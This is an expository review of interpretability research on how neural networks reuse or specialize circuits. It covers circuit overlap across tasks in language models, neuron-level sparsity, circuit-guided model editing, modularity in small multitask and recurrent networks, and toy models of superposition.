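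These results show that more than one edge list is valid, but they are weaker evidence of how the model normally works. To test a circuit alone, the researchers set every other edge to zero, which is a large intervention. The two circuits are also not simple backups for each other. Removing the first circuit's edges leaves about 93% of the second's intact, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give.

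Makou and colleagues are similarly cautious about their results. The evidence directly supports the claims that the search is noisy and that several equally good circuits exist. It is also consistent with the model having independent paths, but proving that they exist would require targeted ablations of several of the circuits.

### Many circuits in tiny networks

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that solved the task perfectly.

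They also tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 descriptions consistent with its activations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

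Wider networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of combinations of a circuit and a description rose from 38 to 910,000. When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that superposition naturally produces many circuits with little overlap. But the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had more alternative circuits when they had spare room and fewer when more tasks had to share it. Finding several circuits for one task is therefore not evidence that a network lacks space. Méloux and colleagues' networks are far simpler than transformers, so the trend may not hold in language models.

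### When different edges show rewiring

Finding a different edge list for each type of input is not enough to show adaptive rewiring. Researchers first need to measure how much the list changes between samples of the same type, then run each circuit on the other type. Rai and colleagues' name and letter circuits for IOI failed when run on the other type of input, while their circuits for copying sequences still worked, in line with the Pythia results.

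Successful transfer does not rule out rewiring either. A model could rely mostly on path P for rare words and path Q for common ones. If each path were sufficient on its own, both circuits would work on both kinds of word, and the transfer test would not reveal the difference. Researchers could look for it by blocking one path in the intact model and checking whether accuracy drops more on rare or common words, but a backup path might hide that effect.

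## Overlap measured in blocks, neurons and features across six tasks

A circuit can work on every version of a task and still reveal little about that task, if the model needs the same parts for everything else it does. To check for this, Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, several of which have little in common. They measured overlap in whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and in individual neurons. The same heads and blocks recurred across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. Neurons were much more specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

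### Consistency and specificity

The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

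For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. This gave one circuit Cᵢ per example. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. A task's circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each example's circuit has 70 components, for instance, and 63 of them are usually in the task circuit, reuse is 90%.

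A circuit is specific if ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. For a task A, measured on 200 separate examples,

specificity gap = drop in A's accuracy after ablating A's circuit − average drop in A's accuracy after ablating each of the other five circuits

A gap of zero means that A's own circuit matters no more to A than the other tasks' circuits do. Li and Subramani also checked whether each circuit matters at all, by comparing it with a random control set of the same size from outside the circuit:

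necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / original accuracy

The table gives the median reuse, and the averages for the other two measures.

| Units and method | Reuse | Specificity gap | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
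| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

These ablations set activations to zero, which can disrupt a model simply because zero is an unusual value. Replacing the activations with averages gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

Reuse depends on how many examples a unit must appear in to count as part of the task circuit. If the circuit includes only components that appear in every example, average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5%. For neurons, reuse is below 2% when they must appear in at least 75% of examples.

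### What random selection would give

If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the units, each unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, and virtually none would appear in 500 or more. The task circuit would be empty and reuse would be 0% for both components and neurons, so even 3.9% is far above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 2,242 neurons per task recur in at least half the examples.

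For components, this baseline is too low, because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. Each example's circuit has room for 24 components, and EAP-IG fills 20 to 24 of those places with blocks. If it picked 22 of the 26 blocks at random for each example, each block would appear in about 85% of the examples. All 26 would enter the task circuit, and reuse would be at least 22/24, or 92%. The measured figures for this model are 91% to 100%, so a general preference for blocks could explain most of them.

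The same preference cannot explain the results in Llama-3.2-3B. Its circuits for individual addition problems each contain all 28 blocks and 42 of the 672 heads. About 29 heads recur in half of the examples. If the heads were chosen at random, each would appear in about 6% of the examples, and none would recur in half of them.

The six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B have about 58 components each, and any two share 30 on average, a Jaccard index of 0.35. Random sets of 58 components would share about five, or about 17 if they had the same numbers of heads and blocks as the real circuits. Blocks are overrepresented in the circuits, which explains roughly half of the overlap.

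It also weakens the ablation results for components. Removing nearly every MLP block from Gemma should disrupt almost any task, so Gemma's specificity gap would be close to zero whatever the blocks do. For the necessity scores, the control set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but Llama's addition circuit contains all 28, which leaves none for the control. Ablating heads instead will probably do less damage, which will make the circuit look more necessary than it is.

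RelP selects fewer blocks in the Gemma models, where its component circuits have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, its gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points, so the average of 5.4 points describes neither group well. The lack of specificity in Llama and Qwen is more informative, because their circuits also contain many heads.

### How the size of the unit affects overlap

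Two tasks are more likely to share a large unit than a small one. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose two unrelated tasks each use a random tenth of the neurons in every block, or about 922. They would share about 92 neurons per block, a Jaccard index of 0.05. But both tasks would use every block, so the index for blocks would be 1.

The real circuits show a less extreme version of this. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG component circuits for any two tasks have an index of at least 0.62. For neurons, the index is at most 0.19 in every model, except between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, where it is 0.35 to 0.56. Those two tasks come from the same set of exam questions, so their higher overlap helps confirm that comparing neuron circuits can detect similarity between tasks.

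Edges also overlap much less than components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit had just enough edges to recover 85% of the model's performance, typically between 0.7% and 3% of all edges. The median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11. Two random circuits, each with 2% of the edges, would have an index of about 0.01, so the overlap is small but above chance.

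Five of the ten tasks were about grammar and word meaning, such as subject–verb agreement, and five needed facts or reasoning, such as IOI and naming capitals. Edge overlap was only slightly higher within the language group (0.15) than between the groups (0.11). But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits in both groups did better on tasks from their own group. As in the earlier transfer experiments, this similarity was largely undetectable from edge counts.

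Neurons may still be the wrong unit if the model represents features as combinations of them. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as features. The SAEs had about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers.

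| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Average reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% to 100% on each task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The features behaved much like neurons, although the average task circuit needed only 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks the researchers tested.

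This doesn't prove that the model has no consistent features. The SAEs left 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept this unexplained part unchanged during ablation, so any mechanism in it continued to work. They also used SAEs on only one model.

### Why the neurons vary between examples

Reuse may be low partly because a model needs different neurons or features for "Mary" and "Susan", even if it uses the same procedure on both. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recur across prompts left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the prompt, while the features that select the name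 differ between prompts.

Reuse is also low because the circuits have a fixed size. Each contains 10% of the neurons, which is about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B. If only a few hundred of these account for most of the circuit's effect, reuse will be low even if those few hundred recur in every example, because the other neurons change. But fixed size isn't the whole explanation. Raising the threshold for shared neurons from half of the examples to 85% lowers their necessity from about 0.51 to between 0.05 and 0.19, so much of what each task needs is in neurons that only some examples use.

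Differences in wording could add to the variation, as they did between the sentence templates that Wu and colleagues tested.

### The components that every task uses

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Circuits chosen at random would almost never have a component common to all six. Even if the random circuits had the same numbers of heads and blocks as the real ones, they would share only about three blocks and no heads. The circuit with the fewest blocks has 16, so 14 shared blocks is close to the maximum possible.

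Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task to see where the three heads attend from the last word of the prompt:

- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. As with the negative mover on Colored Objects, this often means that a head is idle.
- Head 15.18 gives 74% to the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It attends to digits in addition, to "true" and "false" in Boolean logic and to names in IOI.
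- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about nine in ten of the model's heads do.

Head 15.18 is the best candidate for a routine that many tasks share, such as retrieving whatever the prompt makes relevant. But attention patterns don't show what a head writes or how later components use its output. The researchers did not analyse the 14 blocks.

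They tested the shared parts of circuits by ablation, using only components that appeared in all 1,000 examples of a task. They divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Ablating the shared part caused the largest drop in performance on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own, so removing the overlap did not isolate a task-specific mechanism.

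Addition was the exception, because ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least some of these components must be MLP blocks, because individual addition circuits use all 28 blocks, while circuits for the other tasks use 17 to 22 on average. A whole block can therefore matter much more to one task than to others.

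The researchers also tracked component reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, whose checkpoints are public. They measured what share of each example's circuit came from components that appeared in at least 95% of the examples. This share was 44% to 67% during the first 32 billion tokens of training. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and was at most 26% on any task for the rest of the main training stage, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens.

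At the early peak, the model was still near chance on addition, ARC and CopyColors, so the peak is not evidence that it had learned a general solution. It may have processed most inputs in much the same way before its components became more specialized. A final training stage on selected data raised accuracy on CopyColors from 38% to 98% and reuse to 30–33%, but reuse on IOI fell to 7%.

### Three explanations for the overlap

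Li and Subramani suggest one explanation, that MLP blocks are general infrastructure that every task needs. This fits the finding that ablating the shared part does damage across tasks, and that the shared blocks in Llama are nearly the same for all six. It also fits the specificity gaps in Llama and Qwen. The evidence shows that the tasks need the same blocks, but it doesn't show that a block does the same work in each task.

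They next suggest superposition, together with the size of the units, because a block may hold different features for different tasks. The low overlap between neurons fits this, but it supports superposition less strongly. Even without superposition, a block with thousands of neurons can use largely separate neurons for two tasks, as in the example with 922 neurons per task.

The overlap could also come from routines that the model applies in many settings, such as finding and copying relevant information. If so, the lack of specificity reflects how the model generalizes rather than a fault in the circuits. The experiment provides little direct support for this explanation. Researchers would need to show that a shared component does the same job in two tasks, as Merullo and colleagues did when they used inhibition heads from IOI to repair the colour circuit. Li and Subramani did not run such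 a test, and head 15.18's attention is the only clear hint of a common function.

The three explanations are compatible. For example, some of a block's neurons could prepare tokens for every task while others store facts for one task. Infrastructure and unit size together seem enough to explain the overlap in MLP blocks. The heads shared across tasks in Llama are harder to explain this way, because the model has hundreds of heads and random selection would rarely pick the same ones.

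### When the two methods disagree

These results depend on which components the search selects. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have a higher average Jaccard index (0.56) than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23). For neurons, the agreement between the methods is only 0.16. The two methods' scores for components in the same example have an average rank correlation of 0.36.

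Part of the 0.56 arises because EAP-IG selects mostly blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. The set-up may also contribute to the disagreement, because Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the corrupted input but averaged EAP-IG's gradients along the path between the corrupted and clean inputs. Like patching in opposite directions, this difference can change which components look important.

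Even small changes within one family of methods can greatly change which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that two versions of EAP, applied to IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.07. But the circuits had only six and nine edges, and shared one. Their answers also differed from the full model's on about 69% of prompts, so neither circuit explained the model's behavior well.

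The disagreement matters most for claims about particular components. The list of 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B comes from EAP-IG alone, and RelP would probably give a different list. The contrast between components and neurons is better supported because both methods produce it, and both give gaps of more than 26 points for neurons.

### A few hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Because individual neurons tend to be polysemantic, many researchers have trained SAEs to find cleaner units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether this was necessary. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on two tests. The model still preferred the correct verb when they replaced everything except these neurons with its average, and the preference almost disappeared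 when they replaced these neurons with their averages instead.

The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is roughly 0.04% of them. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each position in the prompt, so there could be fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

Two changes made the circuits this small. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, after its final linear map has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, while nothing gives the individual coordinates of the mixed output a special role. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

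The task is narrow, though, with only four sentence templates, and the average activations preserve what the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore have to carry only the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to process the sentence. The connections between neurons were also far less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

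Other tasks show that a neuron can be useful in a circuit without having a simple meaning. In sums of two numbers below 100, one neuron in layer 21 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1, but its automatic description, based on ordinary text, was about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, in layer 23, helped the model answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing this neuron's activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

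These neurons may well be polysemantic, but if only one of the things a neuron responds to occurs in a task, the others won't interfere with an explanation of that task. The results are therefore evidence against the view that neurons are too entangled for circuit analysis. They don't show that each neuron represents one feature, or that a circuit found on one task predicts what its neurons do elsewhere.

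Arora and colleagues also found 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions, and removed them by hand from the circuits in their case studies. General infrastructure can thus appear at the level of neurons too, although these 12 were a small part of the circuits. In the Dallas example, 257 other neurons remained, and the researchers explained the answer using 23 that had especially clear descriptions. They acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

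### Consequences for editing models

Model editing changes a network's weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour without retraining the whole model. Some methods locate the MLP blocks that seem to store a fact, then edit them. If every task depends on the same blocks, an edit could have unintended effects. Li and Subramani therefore argue that targeted editing needs a finer way to locate what should change. They consider the risk less direct for methods that alter a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component.

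A circuit made of shared components can still help in choosing which weights to edit. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited facts in models and tested whether the models could reason with the new facts. For example, after researchers edit a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of that person's country. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for the whole chain of reasoning, then updated only the weights in that circuit. The table compares this method with updating other sets of weights, using 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large.

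| Weights edited | Recall of the new fact | Reasoning with the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73% | 68% |
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
| All MLP blocks | 59% | 26% |
| Random edges, same number as the circuit | 26% | 15% |

The results for MLP blocks suggest that an edit has to reach the heads that pass a fact on, as well as the place where the fact is stored. Yet the circuits were far from unique to each fact. Across 200 facts, their components overlapped much more than random sets of the same size did.

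Despite this overlap, the edits had little effect on general ability. Scores changed by 0.10 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.24 points on a test of common sense. One reason may be the form of the update:

new weights = old weights + (α/r) · BA

Here α is a scaling constant, and B and A are narrow matrices that limit the update to rank r = 32. For a matrix that reads GPT-2 Large's 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the update does not affect inputs in a subspace of at least 1,248 dimensions. An edit can therefore change how a shared component handles one kind of information without changing how it handles most others.

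These benchmarks are too broad to rule out damage to closely related facts. The experiments also tested only one edit at a time, so Zhao and colleagues leave open whether thousands of successive edits would interfere with one another when they pass through the same heads. Editing neurons instead of heads would reduce the overlap between tasks, but most of the important neurons differ between examples, so an edit based on one wording of a fact might miss the neurons that the model uses for another.

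## Small networks trained on several tasks at once

When researchers train a small network on tasks they designed, they know in advance which computations the tasks could share. For example, a single adder could serve two tasks that both require addition. Nobody knows this in advance for a language model, so it is hard to say how much overlap to expect there. In some small-network experiments, the network learned the same operation twice, in separate weights, while in others it used one memory mechanism for many tasks.

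### Finding a function's weights with a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the individual weights that a trained network needs for one function. They compared weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron along different connections. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on all its tasks, then freeze the weights.
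2. Give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
3. Run examples of one function while randomly keeping or deleting weights with these probabilities. Adjust the lᵢ to minimise: error on this function + α Σᵢ lᵢ.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

The second term in step 3 favours a small subnetwork, as with the masks that Mondorf and colleagues trained on activations. If α is too small, the mask keeps unneeded weights, and two functions seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights the function needs. The researchers therefore trained a mask on the full task, raised α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered α slightly.

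Researchers can test the resulting subnetwork by running it alone on a different function, or by inverting the mask, which deletes the subnetwork, and running what remains. Csordás and colleagues used these tests to check whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights each time it computes the same function (reuse).

### Learning addition twice

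To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input selected the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units, which should encourage sharing.

In a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units, the addition subnetwork scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, tending to add even when the input selected multiplication. But the two functions were only partly separate. Deleting the addition weights lowered accuracy on multiplication to 69%, and deleting the multiplication weights, of which there were far more, lowered accuracy on addition to 20%. The functions shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers.

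To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. A feedforward network cannot run both sums through the same weights at once, so the researchers presented one pair of numbers at a time. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps and could therefore use one addition circuit twice. The table shows the accuracy after they deleted the weights for one sum.

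| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | c + d | 99% | 2% |

The low scores are unsurprising, because each mask includes the connections to that sum's own inputs and outputs. The high scores are more informative, because if both sums had depended on one adder in the hidden layers, deleting it would have ruined both.

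A control experiment showed that the method can detect sharing. The researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The two masks then shared almost all their hidden weights. The network could therefore have used the same hidden weights to compute both sums, but training had not produced this solution.

When the researchers left the input and output layers intact and deleted only the hidden weights in one sum's mask, the network still solved about 90% of both sums. The hidden layers seem to contain several subnetworks that can add, much as GPT-2 contains backup name movers. The subnetwork in a mask is sufficient for the task, but it may not include everything the intact network uses.

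Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses weights when it learns tasks in sequence. They used 11 versions of a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo the shuffling, so the later layers could stay the same. After each version, the researchers froze the weights it used but let later versions use them too. While a layer had plenty of free weights, less than 20% of the weights a new version used came from earlier versions. Running out of free weights increased sharing, as did setting the starting probabilities to favour old weights.

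### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used similar masks to test whether networks divide a single task into parts. In one task, a network saw four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the image that broke this rule.

The researchers trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on the whole rule. They then trained a mask on "inside" alone and tested the resulting subnetwork on images that broke only the "inside" part or only the "contact" part. They ran similar tests of grammatical agreement on BERT-Small, a language model with four layers.

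In most cases, the subnetwork did better on its own part of the rule, and deleting it hurt performance on that part more than on the other. The separation was less clear in ResNet50 models trained on a rule about number and contact, where a small subnetwork handled contact but the weights for number were more diffuse. The result for number and two other results did not differ significantly from those for randomly initialized networks. This comparison matters because a mask can sometimes find a useful subnetwork even in random weights.

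Pretraining on ordinary text made the subnetworks in BERT-Small more consistently separate, but pretraining the image models had no clear benefit.

These results are evidence of specialization, since "inside" and "contact" are different functions. They do not test reuse, because each network learned only one rule. Testing reuse would require a network trained on two rules that both include "inside".

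### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Neuroscientists have found much more sharing in recurrent networks. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks based on experiments with animals. In a "pro" task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in an "anti" task, in the opposite direction. Other tasks add a delay or require a comparison of two stimuli. A separate cue input for each task indicates which one to perform.

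After training, many units formed clusters that were active in tasks with a common step. Setting one cluster's output to zero mainly impaired performance on the anti tasks. Other clusters were needed for decisions about one of the two stimulus channels.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated what such clusters do. They used 15 of the tasks, in slightly simplified form, and mostly networks of 128 or 256 units. The network's state is the list of all its units' activities. Leaving out noise, it changes at each time step according to

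new state = 0.8 × old state + 0.2 × σ(W × old state + V × input + b)

where σ is a nonlinear function and W, V and b are fixed after training.

A dynamical motif is a pattern in how a network's state changes that performs a particular computation. One example is an attractor, a set of states that the network moves towards and stays in. A ring attractor is a closed loop of such states, so it can store an angle as a position on the loop. Another is a rotation, which can move stored information into directions that affect the output. A motif can also be a decision boundary, where states on either side move apart.

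The task cue selects among motifs by adding a constant to each unit's input, which changes how the unit responds to the others. A network with one unit is enough to illustrate this. Suppose its weight onto itself is 2, σ is the tanh function and the cue adds u. The unit's activity h stays constant when

h = tanh(2h + u)

If u = 0, the activity settles near 0.96 from any positive starting value and near −0.96 from any negative one, so the unit retains the sign of its starting value. If u = 1, the activity always settles near 0.995 and that information is lost. The weight is 2 in both cases. In a transformer, attention similarly lets the input change which connections matter while the weights stay fixed.

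### A shared memory for two tasks

In the MemoryPro task, a stimulus appears at some angle and then disappears, and after a delay the network has to respond in that direction. MemoryAnti is the same except that the network has to respond in the opposite direction.

In a network trained on both tasks, the cue sent the network's state to a different place for each task while the stimulus was present. Afterward, both tasks used the same ring attractor to store the response direction. During the delay, such a ring lies in directions of state space that do not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that do.

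Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the tasks shared a ring by changing one task's cue into the other's in steps of 5%. At each step, they located the fixed points, where the network's state stops changing. The ring moved smoothly from one task to the other without breaking up. But the fixed points for a delayed anti task and an immediate pro task were not connected in this way, although a different path between the cues might have connected them.

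The researchers also found shared motifs in networks that were nearly ten times as large and trained without noise. They concluded that limited resources did not cause the sharing. This finding is evidence against the general explanation that networks share motifs because they lack room.

In a network trained on all 15 tasks, deleting one cluster of units impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the network's behaviour hardly changed while the stimulus was present, but the ring no longer rotated properly when it was time to respond. Deleting a different cluster disrupted MemoryAnti and left MemoryPro almost unchanged. The match between clusters and motifs is approximate, because the cut-off for dividing units into clusters is arbitrary and the researchers combined two clusters for some tests.

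### Learning a task through its cue

If a network already has the motifs a new task needs, it should be able to learn the task without changing its recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti. They then froze the existing weights and trained only the weights from a new cue, one for each unit, which was enough for the networks to learn MemoryAnti.

Earlier training on just two tasks, a delayed anti task and MemoryPro, worked about as well as training on all 14. MemoryAnti combines the response reversal from the first with the memory from the second. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the reversal learned more slowly and less reliably. They developed a new way to process the stimulus but still reused the old memory. The networks learned two tasks less well through the cue alone. These tasks require judging whether stimuli match, and they use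 more distinctive motifs.

Yang and colleagues had already found that a combination of other tasks' cues can sometimes replace a task's own cue. Their networks were trained on the delayed anti task along with the rest, and they also performed it well when given "anti + delayed pro − pro" instead of its own cue. A similar combination failed for a matching task.

### Specialized directions without specialized units

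Yang and colleagues found few clusters in networks that used tanh, whose output can be negative. Driscoll and colleagues suspected that these networks had similar structure along directions that combined many units. They argued that restricting units to positive activity and penalising high activity together favour separate units for each motif.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this idea on a network trained on 11 tasks. They compared an anti task with a task of identifying the stronger of two stimuli. For each pair of candidate subspaces (sets of directions), they deleted one subspace at a time and checked whether this reduced performance on one task but not the other. They scored the result on an index where 0 means no such separation. The softplus function in the table allows only positive outputs.

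| What the researchers deleted | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore had separate mechanisms for the two tasks, which the earlier unit-by-unit analysis could not detect. Saha and colleagues distinguish this from superposition, since two computations can involve every neuron and still use separate directions. The two tasks share no computation, so the result is about specialization, not reuse.

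*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) checks for reuse without relying on similar activity. Hazelden calculated how a small disturbance at one moment would affect a 256-unit network's later states, then compared these effects across the 15 tasks. The similarity of the effects distinguished task pairs known to share a motif from other pairs, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

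That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the similarity comes from timing. In a comparison with fewer trials, the real score was 0.92, but shuffling the motif labels within each stage of a trial still gave 0.81. The measure of unit activity that Driscoll and colleagues had used scored 0.94, slightly higher than the real score. Two tasks on remembering a category were also an exception, because disturbances in them had effects in substantially different directions in Hazelden's network. Driscoll and colleagues had found that two such tasks shared their attractors, so tasks that share an attractor may still differ in the dynamics around it.

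### Why some networks copy and others share

Csordás and colleagues asked which weights each function needs, while Driscoll and colleagues compared fixed points and clusters of units. Two tasks could use the same ring attractor and still depend on partly different weights, and only a mask experiment on Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks would show whether they do.

Recurrence alone does not explain the difference, because the LSTM also learned addition twice. The layout of the inputs and outputs is a more likely cause. In the double-addition task, each sum had its own input and output units, so the hidden layers initially received different signals for the same numbers. To reuse one adder, the network would have had to learn to translate both pairs into a common format and send each answer to the right output units. Csordás and colleagues argue that this is hard for ordinary networks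 to learn because the same weights must both move and transform information. By contrast, most of the recurrent tasks share their stimulus inputs, and all share their outputs.

Two tasks can have the same inputs and outputs and still use different motifs, as the delayed anti and immediate pro tasks do. Tasks may also be able to share a motif without sharing inputs. Driscoll and colleagues found a common ring attractor for two tasks that receive their stimuli through separate channels. Those tasks had the same outputs, however, so the result doesn't show whether tasks that differ in both inputs and outputs can share a motif.

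Attention can move information between positions in a transformer, but Csordás and colleagues doubt that this is enough for general reuse of circuits. A layer could use one multiplier at two positions to compute a × b + c × d. For a × b × c, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so the model needs another multiplier in a later layer.

The amount of freedom during training may also affect how much a network reuses its circuits. Driscoll and colleagues froze the recurrent weights before teaching MemoryAnti, so the network largely had to build on its existing dynamics. In the shuffled-digit experiment, free weights were available, and training mostly used those. It is unclear how much the recurrent networks would reuse their motifs if all their weights could change while they learned a new task.

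A penalty on the weights could in principle discourage duplicate circuits. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a feedforward network on five calculations, including a + b, a × b and a(a + b), with a penalty that favours weights close to zero. The penalty made the deepest hidden layer much more specialized, while the first hidden layer stayed largely shared across calculations.

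They then extracted the weights for addition and multiplication and connected the two parts by hand. The addition part computed a + b, and the multiplication part multiplied the result by a. With stronger penalties, this chain computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network. The parts are therefore reusable, but the experiment does not show that the network reuses them. The network computes all five answers in a single pass and cannot send the output of its addition part back to its input.

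Other recent studies find that sharing depends on the task. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports partial reuse in a network that learned x² + y² alongside addition and multiplication, with some layers common to all three. A frequency typical of the network's addition circuit also appeared in its computation of x² + y², but not in a network trained on x² + y² alone. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 recurrent networks trained on five tasks about choosing between options. The networks used largely overlapping directions for four of the tasks. The fifth task presented the options one after another, which requires memory, and for it the networks used directions almost perpendicular to the rest.

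In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026), a recurrent network given task cues used similar dynamics in the same subspace for all five movement tasks.

None of these experiments separates the possible causes. A future experiment could do so by training the same recurrent network on the same tasks several times, replacing more of the shared inputs and outputs with separate ones each time, and applying both weight masks and fixed-point analysis to each version.

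## Toy models that store more features than they have dimensions

Superposition would explain why networks share parts between unrelated tasks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether small networks use it. They generated the features themselves, so they could see how a trained network stored each one. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, and individual neurons responded to several features.

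### The model

The input is a list f of n feature values. The network compresses it into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = W f

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and Wᵀ reads each feature along the same direction. The constants in b can shift each reading, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

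loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

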